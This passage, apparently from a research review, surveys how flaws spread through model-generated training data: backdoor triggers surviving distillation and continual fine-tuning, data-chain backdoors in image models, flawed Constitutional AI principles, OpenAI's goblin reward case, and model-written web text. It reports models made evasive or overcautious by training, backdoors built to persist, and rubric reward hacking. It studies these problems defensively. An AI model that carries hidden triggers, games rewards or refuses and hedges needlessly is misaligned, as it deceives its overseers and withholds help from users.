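| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
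| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end | 100% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When triggers were placed randomly, students were less selective than their teachers in all nine teacher-student pairs, but for different reasons. In Qwen, the backdoor did not pass to the students. In Gemma it did, but students refused more often than their teachers after strings unrelated to the trigger. When triggers were placed at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had refused after almost any two letters at the end of a request, while their students did so less than half the time.

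The students without a teacher trained on the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the ordinary ones and the fixed refusal for the 150 that contained the trigger. In Llama and Gemma, these students learned a trigger at the end of the prompt almost as selectively as the students with a teacher. The 150 examples were enough to teach the backdoor, so replacing the poisoned teacher with a clean source of answers would not have removed it while the refusals stayed in the data.

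The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did need its teacher. When Sumit and colleagues trained more Qwen students on only the teacher's written answers, without its probabilities, selectivity for a trigger at the end reached 0.40. The training data contained the same refusals after the trigger as the data for students without a teacher, so the gain must have come from the 2,850 answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can fit answers from a related model more easily than human-written ones, which leaves more capacity for the poisoned examples. A hidden signal like the one that carried the owl preference is a less likely cause, because the teacher and student started from different models.

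When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students' selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family. Qwen students did not learn a trigger at the end of the prompt from 60 triggered prompts, but they did from 150, and increasing the number to 300 added little. This resembles the threshold that Souly and colleagues found between 100 and 250 documents. But the dataset always had 3,000 prompts, so the share of triggered prompts rose with their number.

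The result of a backdoor test also depends on where in the request the developer puts the trigger. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused 44 to 89 percent of requests that had it in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of those requests, but 85 to 88 percent of requests with the trigger at the end. A developer who tested both teacher and student with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had almost removed the backdoor.

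These results come from one string, one kind of refusal and models with at most four billion parameters. Sumit and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus with a trigger in 5 percent of its prompts is an extreme case.

### Backdoors that survive distillation

Some triggers can reach a student even when the prompts are clean, but the six existing backdoors that De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested first in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* barely did. These backdoors made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the poisoned teachers complied with 10 to 93 percent of the requests. After distillation on Alpaca's instructions, the students complied with less than 6 percent, close to their rate without the trigger. The triggers rarely occurred in those instructions, so this result agrees with Liang and colleagues' findings.

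De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers made of several common words. The full combination was rare, so the teacher seldom showed the planted behaviour when generating training data. But the individual words occurred often, and each slightly raised the teacher's probability of the planted behaviour. The students trained on these probabilities, and the small increases accumulated.

In one test, the planted behaviour was answering in French. A Llama 2 teacher did this for 90 percent of prompts with the full trigger. Its student did it for 63 percent of prompts with the full trigger and 2 percent without the trigger. When the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests, the student complied with 25 percent of them with the trigger and 5 percent without it. Transfer weakened when the researchers removed instructions containing any of the trigger words, which supports their explanation.

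In a Qwen pair, the student complied with 63 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45 percent when it was absent. Much of the apparent backdoor in that student is therefore a general loss of safety training, which any user could discover by making a harmful request.

This route depends on the student receiving the teacher's probabilities, which Self-Instruct and many other loops do not pass on. But Chaudhari and colleagues found that the bias they studied passed through text alone, and that adding the probabilities raised the student's rate by at most 4 points.

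### Backdoors that survive further training

In continual training, a backdoor can also pass to the next model through the parameters, but it then has to survive training on data that never contain the trigger.

Souly and colleagues took a model that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger and continued its training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. Three versions of it had all worked almost every time at first, but they weakened at different speeds depending on how the experimenters had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

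In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, before | Ordinary trigger, after | Trigger designed to last, after |
|---|---|---|---|
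| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% |

The triggers designed to last still worked 99 to 100 percent of the time after further training on programming and mathematics, when that training also included some clean film reviews. Without those reviews, the rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67 percent, and the model judged 81 percent of reviews correctly instead of 88 percent. The clean reviews never contained the trigger, but they preserved the backdoor along with the skill. A developer who keeps old data to stop a model from forgetting may therefore also preserve a backdoor, even after removing every poisoned example.

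Cui and colleagues used existing human-made datasets. In a self-training loop, the poisoned model itself would generate the new data. If none of its prompts contained the trigger, that data would contain about as few planted answers as theirs, and ordinary backdoors would probably fade in a similar way.

### The same step in image models

Developers also train image classifiers on pictures from image generators, and a planted pattern can pass from the generator to the classifier. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a faint pattern to every training picture of one target class, such as airplanes, and trained a generator on the altered dataset. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. They counted the attack as successful when the classifier assigned a picture with the pattern to the target class, whatever the picture showed.

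A simple pattern worked 96.8 percent of the time when the experimenters put it directly into the classifier's training data, and 99.6 percent when it came from the generator. More detailed patterns worked less often when they came from the generator. One fell from 98.8 to 63.3 percent because the generator did not reproduce the fine details reliably.

When only half of the target pictures contained the simple pattern, its success also fell, from 91.4 percent with direct poisoning to 76.3 percent through the generator. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing the pattern less consistently after learning from a mix of clean and marked pictures.

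The hidden pattern could spread here, when a rare string in text did not, because ordinary prompts triggered it. Every request for an airplane called for the pattern, even if the person making the request didn't mention it, and airplanes make up 10 percent of a balanced set of ten classes. Testing accuracy on clean pictures did not reveal the problem, since the classifier trained with the extra data was slightly more accurate than one trained without it.

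### From one step to many rounds

The distillation and image experiments each cover only one step from a teacher or generator to a new model, often a smaller one.

If each round restarts the model, replaces the earlier data and uses prompts that never contain the trigger, an ordinary rare trigger should disappear after one round, because the student does not acquire the backdoor and so cannot pass it on. If the data accumulates instead, the poisoned seed examples stay in it. The clean examples added in each round may then do little to weaken their effect, if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

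A developer might also reuse a set of prompts that contains the trigger. Suppose 150 of 3,000 prompts contain it, as in the experiments by Sumit and colleagues. A Llama student trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt refuses 97 percent of such prompts, so its successor would be trained on about 145 refusals. With a randomly placed trigger, the student refuses only 47 percent, so the successor would be trained on about 71 refusals and 79 ordinary answers to prompts with the trigger. The trigger at the end could plausibly persist for many rounds, while the randomly placed one would probably fade.

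Self-Instruct could generate instructions containing a trigger by itself. A seed instruction with an odd code word would appear in 6 of every 175 prompts for new instructions. If GPT-3 copied the word into one in ten of the instructions it wrote from those prompts, a run of 52,445 instructions would contain about 180 with the trigger. But the unmodified GPT-3 has no backdoor, so it would normally answer these instructions as it would any others, which would train the next model to ignore the code word. The danger would be greater if the poisoned task were among the fixed examples in GPT-3's prompts for writing answers, like the *Dr. No* task, or if developers trained the model on the seed data before it generated anything.

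A bias that ordinary requests bring out is more likely to reach the next model. In the one-task experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, the odds of an advertisement rose by a factor of about 1.5 from teacher to student. If the odds rose by the same factor in every later round, the rate would go from 77 percent in the first student to 83 percent in the second and 91 percent in the fourth. But one round is weak evidence for this forecast, because later rounds can behave quite differently from the first, as they did with the owl preference. Including clean review summaries in each round would also tend to reduce the advertising.

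Backdoors can also turn into biases of this kind. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 2 percent of ordinary requests with no added string, while their students refused 12 percent. A model trained on such a student's answers to ordinary requests could learn to refuse without ever seeing the trigger. Some of the students' refusals may reflect a general tendency of small models to refuse. A flaw this common would also be much easier to notice than the original backdoor, since any test with ordinary requests would reveal it.

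## Flaws in the written principles that guide self-generated feedback

A planted trigger spreads only if some prompts call for it, whereas a written principle can affect the answer to any prompt. The best-known method that relies on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed at the AI company Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Its seed data are a short list of principles, called the *constitution*, which a model uses to correct and rank its own answers.

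### Where the wording enters

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will also help with harmful tasks, such as getting into a neighbour's wifi.

1. **Answer.** The model recommends an app for the purpose.
2. **Critique.** A program adds a written request to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy.
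3. **Revision.** Another written request tells the model to remove the harmful content, and the model now advises against hacking. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The developers train a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
5. **Comparison.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then receives both answers and a principle, such as to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
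6. **Preference model.** The developers train a model on these comparisons, and on human comparisons for helpfulness, to give any answer a score.
7. **Reinforcement learning.** Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The wording of a principle is used at steps 2, 3 and 5, and the other training steps build its effects into the models. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the revisions and 16 for the comparisons, and the program picked one at random for each revision or comparison. With 182,831 prompts, each revision principle guided about 45,700 revisions, and each comparison principle guided about 11,400 comparisons.

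A flawed principle pushes thousands of judgements in the same direction in every round that uses the same constitution, whereas a wrong answer in a training set is a single example that other examples may contradict. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that AI feedback will instil flawed principles "consistently and efficiently".

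Drawing principles at random limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. Bai and colleagues found that preference models were more robust with 16 principles than with one. But many of their principles were similar, and drawing at random does not reduce the effect of a flaw they all share.

### A principle that favours hedging

Suppose a developer writes the principle "Choose the response that is less likely to mislead the user", with a matching request for critiques. A user asks whether ibuprofen lowers a fever, and the model answers that it does, usually within an hour. The model then criticizes this answer because some people cannot take ibuprofen, and revises it to say that ibuprofen may help some people, that effects vary and that the user should ask a doctor. Later critiques lead to more qualifications, and fine-tuning teaches the next model this style.

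At the comparison step, the feedback model receives a plain answer and a hedged one, both true. It chooses the hedged answer slightly more often because that answer is harder to fault. The preference model learns to score hedging higher and may do so even for questions about history or cooking. The developer could reread the principle many times without noticing the problem, because it does not mention hedging and no other principle discourages vagueness.

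A simplified calculation shows how much depends on whether other principles have the same leaning. If the feedback model chooses the hedged answer with average probability *q*, reinforcement learning changes the odds of a hedged answer to

new odds = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^{1/β}

where β again sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Let *q* be 60 percent under a principle that favours hedging and 50 percent under the others, and let β be 0.1. The formula assumes that the preference model learns the average exactly and that training reaches its optimum.

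| Principles that favour hedging | Hedged answers before | Hedged answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 of 16 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 of 16 | 20% | 65% |
| 16 of 16 | 20% | 94% |

Anthropic had already had a similar problem with a written instruction to people. In an earlier project, it asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers. An evasive reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, and the resulting models often gave such replies to sensitive questions. Bai and colleagues think the instruction probably produced much of the data that favoured evasion. In their new tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. But the older comparisons remained in the training data for their human-feedback models and probably still rewarded evasion.

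A constitution is easier to correct, because a model can redo the comparisons after each change. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, some answers became harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers. This seemed to help, although they judged the improvement by impression.

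### Changing only the principles

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, isolated the effect of the principles' wording. They targeted five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having its own identity. For each trait, they generated questions with pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose between the answers using one of four principles written for that trait. They then trained a preference model on these choices.

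They then trained a second preference model, changing only the principles. The feedback model judged the same pairs again, this time using nine general principles that were all variations on doing what is best for humanity. In tests that paired a risky answer with a harmless one, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. But for self-identity, the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. The general principles also worked well only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

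The next experiment used general principles for reinforcement learning. When the preference model had also learned from human judgements of helpfulness, the trained model was almost as harmless as one trained with the original constitution. Without those judgements, the trained model performed best around step 250 and then became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it referred the user to human experts. None of the nine principles recommends evasion, but none discourages it, just as nothing discouraged vagueness in the hedging example.

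This counted as a flaw on one measure but not on another. Crowdworkers marked the evasive model down because they were instructed to. On an automatic harmfulness score, it came out as the safest of the three models compared, so a developer who relied on that score would have chosen it.

### Principles that models follow and principles they do not

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *C3AI* whether training a model on a constitution makes it follow each principle in the constitution. They trained one version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 58 principles from Anthropic and another with 15 of them. Both versions and the untrained baseline answered 300 prompts. For each of the 58 principles, a judge model then chose between a trained model's answer and the baseline's. The table shows how often the judge chose the trained models' answers.

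| Principle | Framing | Trained with 58 | Trained with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | negative | 63% | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | negative | 62% | 63% |
| Child-safe content | positive | 55% | 56% |
| Friendly response | positive | 26% | 23% |
| Humanity first | positive | 25% | 24% |
| Ethical sensitivity | negative | 23% | 21% |
| Average of all 58 | | 46% | 46% |

The judge rated the trained models lower, on average, than the baseline at following the principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models do well on negatively framed principles, which name something to avoid, and struggle with positive, abstract ones. But framing explains only part of the pattern, since ethical sensitivity is framed negatively and came last, while child-safe content is framed positively and did fairly well.

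The two columns are also very similar. The 15 principles did not include caution about medical advice, but the model trained with them scored slightly higher on such caution than the model trained with all 58. Training seems to have made both models' answers safer in general instead of teaching each principle separately. Both models resisted misuse better than the baseline. A flaw in one principle might therefore have little effect of its own when many are used together, or it might affect the score for a different principle. The judge was itself a small Llama model, so some low scores may reflect how it interpreted the principle.

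Before training, positively framed principles had 27 percent higher odds than negatively framed ones of leading a judge model to the answer people preferred. Testing a principle on a judge is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will follow it after training.

### A readable list and the model's reading of it

A page of principles is far easier to review than tens of thousands of preference labels. As *Living constitutions* (2026) puts it, people can read, cite and argue with a constitution. Anyone who notices that all 16 principles concern harm and none concerns vagueness can add a principle about vagueness. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a process in which a language model also helps find flaws, by producing situations where a rule would give the wrong result and then proposing amendments.

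The feedback model has to interpret the written principles in each case, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the model's understanding of a principle comes from its pretraining data. Kundu and colleagues consider this a potentially huge problem for general principles, because the interpretation will depend on culture and language. For example, two models might both apply the principle that an answer should respect the user, but differ on whether blunt criticism meets it.

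In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed that the same written principles can affect models differently. They reversed a set of human preferences, so that rejected answers counted as correct, and had GPT-4o write principles to match. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed preferences 27 percent of the time without these principles and 66 percent with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A flawed principle may therefore have little effect when it opposes a model's existing preferences, and a stronger model may follow it more closely. In *Reflect* (2026), a model's feedback sometimes followed principles it probably already held, such as helpfulness, instead of the ones in its prompt. Changing the prompts reduced the problem.

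Developers can look for such differences by testing the text on models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between principles in developers' published guidelines. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguous cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the same constitution to models from different companies and examining where their judgements differ. Models from one family may share a misreading, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they have read the text correctly.

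Findeis and colleagues' method can also infer principles from a model's choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, and a program keeps those that best help a model reproduce the choices. In the hedging example, the method might produce "choose the answer with more qualifications", which the developer could compare with the original sentence. But different lists of principles can explain the same choices, so the result is only partial evidence of how the model interpreted that sentence.

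### Training on documents that state principles

In 2026, several groups studied *alignment midtraining*, a different way to use principles. Before teaching a model to chat, developers train it on articles, stories or other documents that describe the principles or show an AI following them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter that distributes work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable.

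When profit later conflicted with the charter, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. On two such rules, training on the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller Gemma model. These results come from a simple task, mostly with one run per setting. They suggest that a flawed principle matters less when documents only describe it than when it determines which answers a model trains on.

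OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also found that the influence of documents can fade. The researchers trained one model on stories about AIs behaving well and another on stories about AIs behaving badly. The models differed as expected on questions close to the stories, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests and after reasoning training. The researchers used the stories in a single stage, before much other training, whereas Constitutional AI applies its principles again at every comparison.

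A sound principle can also produce flawed training data when a model turns it into examples. In June 2026, Callum McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind described training Gemini 3 Flash from a short document of desirable traits. For the trait "appropriate agency", a stronger Gemini model wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but none showed when to answer directly, and the trained model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

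Reading the traits document or any single example would not have revealed this problem, so the team had a language model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns, then counted each pattern across a larger sample. In one dataset, more than a fifth of the examples opened by validating the user's feelings. After the team removed those examples and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell only from 26 to 20 percent.

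### How far the evidence reaches over several rounds

A search found no experiment that introduces a subtle flaw into a principle and tracks it over several rounds of retraining. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) uses a similar method, inverting harmless principles and producing toxic text through repeated critique and revision. It shows that the procedure can also follow harmful principles, but because its constitution is deliberately toxic, it provides little evidence about the effects of a small mistake that an author overlooked.

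The nearest evidence on unintended flaws concerns *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after training. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual errors or irrelevance. So even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the list is incomplete. This effect appeared within one training run.

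Two other experiments ran for more rounds but measured different things. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), models found their own principles over four rounds of training. The list from one small Qwen model contained many variations on "clarity", which suggests that a model's tendencies can shape a constitution it writes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, in one case 101 times. Values such as honesty and curiosity persisted in the prompts while the wording changed. Stroganov did not retrain the models, and the finding does not cover how they behaved.

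In continual training, a flawed principle could create the kind of steady preference that made traits grow in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments. Hedging would more likely level off if training restarted each round.

Experimenters could test this by adapting the comparison by Kundu and colleagues. They could write two constitutions that differ in one sentence and run several rounds with each, using the same prompts and starting model.

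## What has been observed in deployed models

Companies that sell chatbots seldom publish controlled comparisons of this kind. More often, someone notices an odd habit in a released model and then looks for the cause. The best-documented investigation is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why several generations of the company's models mentioned goblins more and more often.

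### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the search to include them. After the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words usually appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

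The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, released in early 2026. This time the company found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. The personality came from a system prompt that told the model, among other things, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt mention no creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common as elsewhere:

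(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games or programming. But the model changed too. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881 percent, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those with creature words against other answers to the same task. The reward that stood out was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A reward with no such preference would do so in about half of them. A share of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets, and even with only 21, chance alone would produce a share that high only about once in 75 audits.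 OpenAI found this reward by looking through several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Suppose "goblin" occurs in 39 of every 1,000 Nerdy answers and in 1 of every 2,000 others. If both rates double, Nerdy users see 39 more answers with the word per 1,000, while everyone else sees one more per 2,000. Most users would not notice so small a change for a long time.

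### From the reward to the next model's training data

OpenAI describes the growth as a loop of five steps, and its evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| 2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words | The reward favoured such answers in most datasets |
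| 3. The model uses the words more often in the answers it writes during training | Mentions rose over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| 4. Developers reuse answers of this kind for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| 5. The model produces the words even more readily | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did, but no test isolates the effect of SFT |

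If a user asks why a program crashes, a model might write one answer that attributes the crash to a missing comma and another that attributes it to "a goblin in the parser", with both solving the problem. The second receives a higher reward because it is more playful, so training makes similar answers more likely. Someone assembling SFT data for the next model might then pick the goblin answer because it is correct and well explained. The new model learns to reproduce it, possibly without any instruction to be nerdy.

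The first three steps don't require reusing data. They are selection, which multiplies the odds of whatever behavior earns more reward. The last two steps could pass the habit to a new model even if that model was never trained with the faulty reward.

Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users began to see them mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's parameters. The fall therefore does not mean that the model itself had become less likely to mention goblins.

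GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even when Nerdy responses were excluded. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause, so removing the personality from the product came too late to keep the words out of its training data. A search of the data also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

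For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data that contained the words. For GPT-5.5, it resorted to instructing Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex's prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the prompt contained it twice.

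### Reused answers or a reward that generalised

The goblins are a clear case of amplification across released models, but the flaw grew because a reward repeatedly reinforced it, not because it entered once and was then copied. In this respect, the case is more like the DPO loop of Roe and colleagues, where traits grew reliably, than their SFT loop, where traits mostly did not grow.

It is unclear how much the reused answers added to the habit. During training, creature words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that reinforcement learning can spread a habit by itself. The main evidence that reuse contributed is that GPT-5.5's SFT data included creature words, but OpenAI does not say what share of the examples contained them or which of those examples an earlier model had written. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward, since its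 training started before OpenAI discovered the problem.

Training four versions of the same model could separate the effects of the reward and the creature words in the SFT data: one version with both, one with only the reward, one with only the words, and one with neither. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the data together, which is a sensible way to fix a product but doesn't show how much each cause contributed. There also appears to be no published count of how often later models such as GPT-6 mention goblins, so it is not publicly known whether the mentions declined.

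Outsiders could confirm the rise in creature words but had trouble reproducing it on demand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites figures from LM Arena, a site where users compare models, that show these words rising in the site's traffic. The post also reports its own test of five GPT models, which were asked short questions ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, and it answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G.

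*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* interprets these results as evidence against a training artifact and leans towards explaining the goblins as a habit that coding sometimes brings out. OpenAI's audit points to training instead, but the small test is still informative. A habit of using goblins in metaphors may not show up when someone asks about goblins directly, much as the owl preference disappeared under an empty system prompt.

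### Stray tokens that earn a reward

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process during the training of a smaller model, whose written reasoning contained short bursts of apparently random tokens. The text mostly continues normally after a burst, and the model can still reach the right answer. The reward for the answer then also reinforces the gibberish, as with the false claims that Atmakuru and Goyal studied. The developers found that this is likely to make the gibberish more common.

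Gibberish is easy for a person to recognise but harder to filter automatically. The developers flagged tokens that were both rare and very improbable in context, with a cut-off two nats below a uniform guess. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means a probability below about 1 in 740,000. The rule was useful for monitoring, but they judged it too unreliable for deciding which answers should lose their reward or which tokens to skip in training. They say the flaw probably reinforced itself. Because it arose during a training run, it is evidence about rewards rather than seed data.

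### Models that name the wrong developer

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another company. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. Such claims look like a clear sign that a model was trained on another model's output. *Just Ask* infers that text from these three companies dominates the data that others use for fine-tuning.

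A model trained on thousands of ChatGPT's answers could plausibly learn to call itself ChatGPT, but the same claim can arise in other ways. Web pages contain many conversations with ChatGPT, which a developer may collect without meaning to train on another model's output. A company may also build on another developer's open model and inherit its identity through the parameters. Some claims look invented. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, which is hard to explain by a large share of training data coming from a leading laboratory.

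The causes of earlier cases are also uncertain. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, directed a user to an OpenAI page for developers. People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name, but iFlytek denied this and attributed the resemblance to similar training datasets. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Its Chinese training text may have contained Wenxin's answers, but the claim alone does not prove this. GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3, which it could have learned from ordinary articles written before its release.

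Even where reuse is the cause, these cases show a false statement passing from one model to another, but they do not show it becoming more frequent over further rounds.

### Models that give more and more similar answers

If developers keep training models on one another's output, the models might grow more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models and measured how unusual their answers were. Among 58 models from six major developers, newer releases tended to give more conventional answers than older ones from the same developer. The correlation was weak (−0.27) and would arise by chance about 4 times in 100.

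The trend was also uneven. On the census's scale, where a higher score means less conventional answers, GPT models' scores fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek models' scores rose from 1.61 to 3.23, then fell to between 1.8 and 1.9. Newer models may also differ in size, and the comparison could not separate the effect of size from that of generation.

Other parts of training could also make models more uniform. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Cornell University research on about 20,000 stories written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eleven words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the name "Elias", accounted for much of the repetition, and 88 percent of the stories contained them. The suggested cause is safety and alignment training, which all three companies carry out. A pattern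 shared by several models is therefore weak evidence that one learned it from another.

### Model-written text on the web

A feedback loop can form even when developers do not deliberately reuse a model's answers, because users publish those answers on websites that developers later collect for training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet text among the model's training data, alongside material from partners, users, trainers and researchers, but does not give the proportion that is model-generated.

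Dolezal, Alam and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) estimated how much model-written text is available to collect, and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. They ran a detector called Pangram v3 on English-language sites from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months, beginning before ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

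Two later measurements cover a broader mix of pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026, and Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used 10,000 pages collected in July 2026.

| Measurement | Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | about 35%, written or assisted by AI |
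| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in several languages, August 2026 | nearly 25% contain some |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% show significant signs |
| Pew Research Center | Pages from that month with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |

The age of the pages explains much of the difference. If 35 percent of the newer pages show signs of AI and none of the older ones do, an overall share of 10 percent means that about 29 percent of the pages are newer. This is a rough check, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code and they are not a random sample. The studies also use different criteria, so a page with one generated paragraph might count as containing AI text in one study without showing significant signs of AI authorship in another.

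Detectors flagged close to zero percent of pages from before 2022, when models wrote very little, so they rarely mistake older human writing for AI text. Writing by people who have since picked up the style of chatbots could be harder to classify.

The amount of AI text in a training set also depends on which pages the developer chooses. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found less AI text on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and least on the pages most central to the web's network of links. A training set that favours such pages would probably contain less AI text than the web as a whole. None of these studies measured what developers trained on.

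Web text is therefore no longer entirely fresh data, because models wrote some of it. If 35 percent of the pages are model-written, 2 percent of those contain a certain mistake, and the human-written pages never do, then 0.7 percent of the supposedly fresh data contains the mistake. With a copying factor of 1.1 and a fifth of each round's data taken from the web, the mistake settles at about 1.2 percent of the mixture instead of vanishing.

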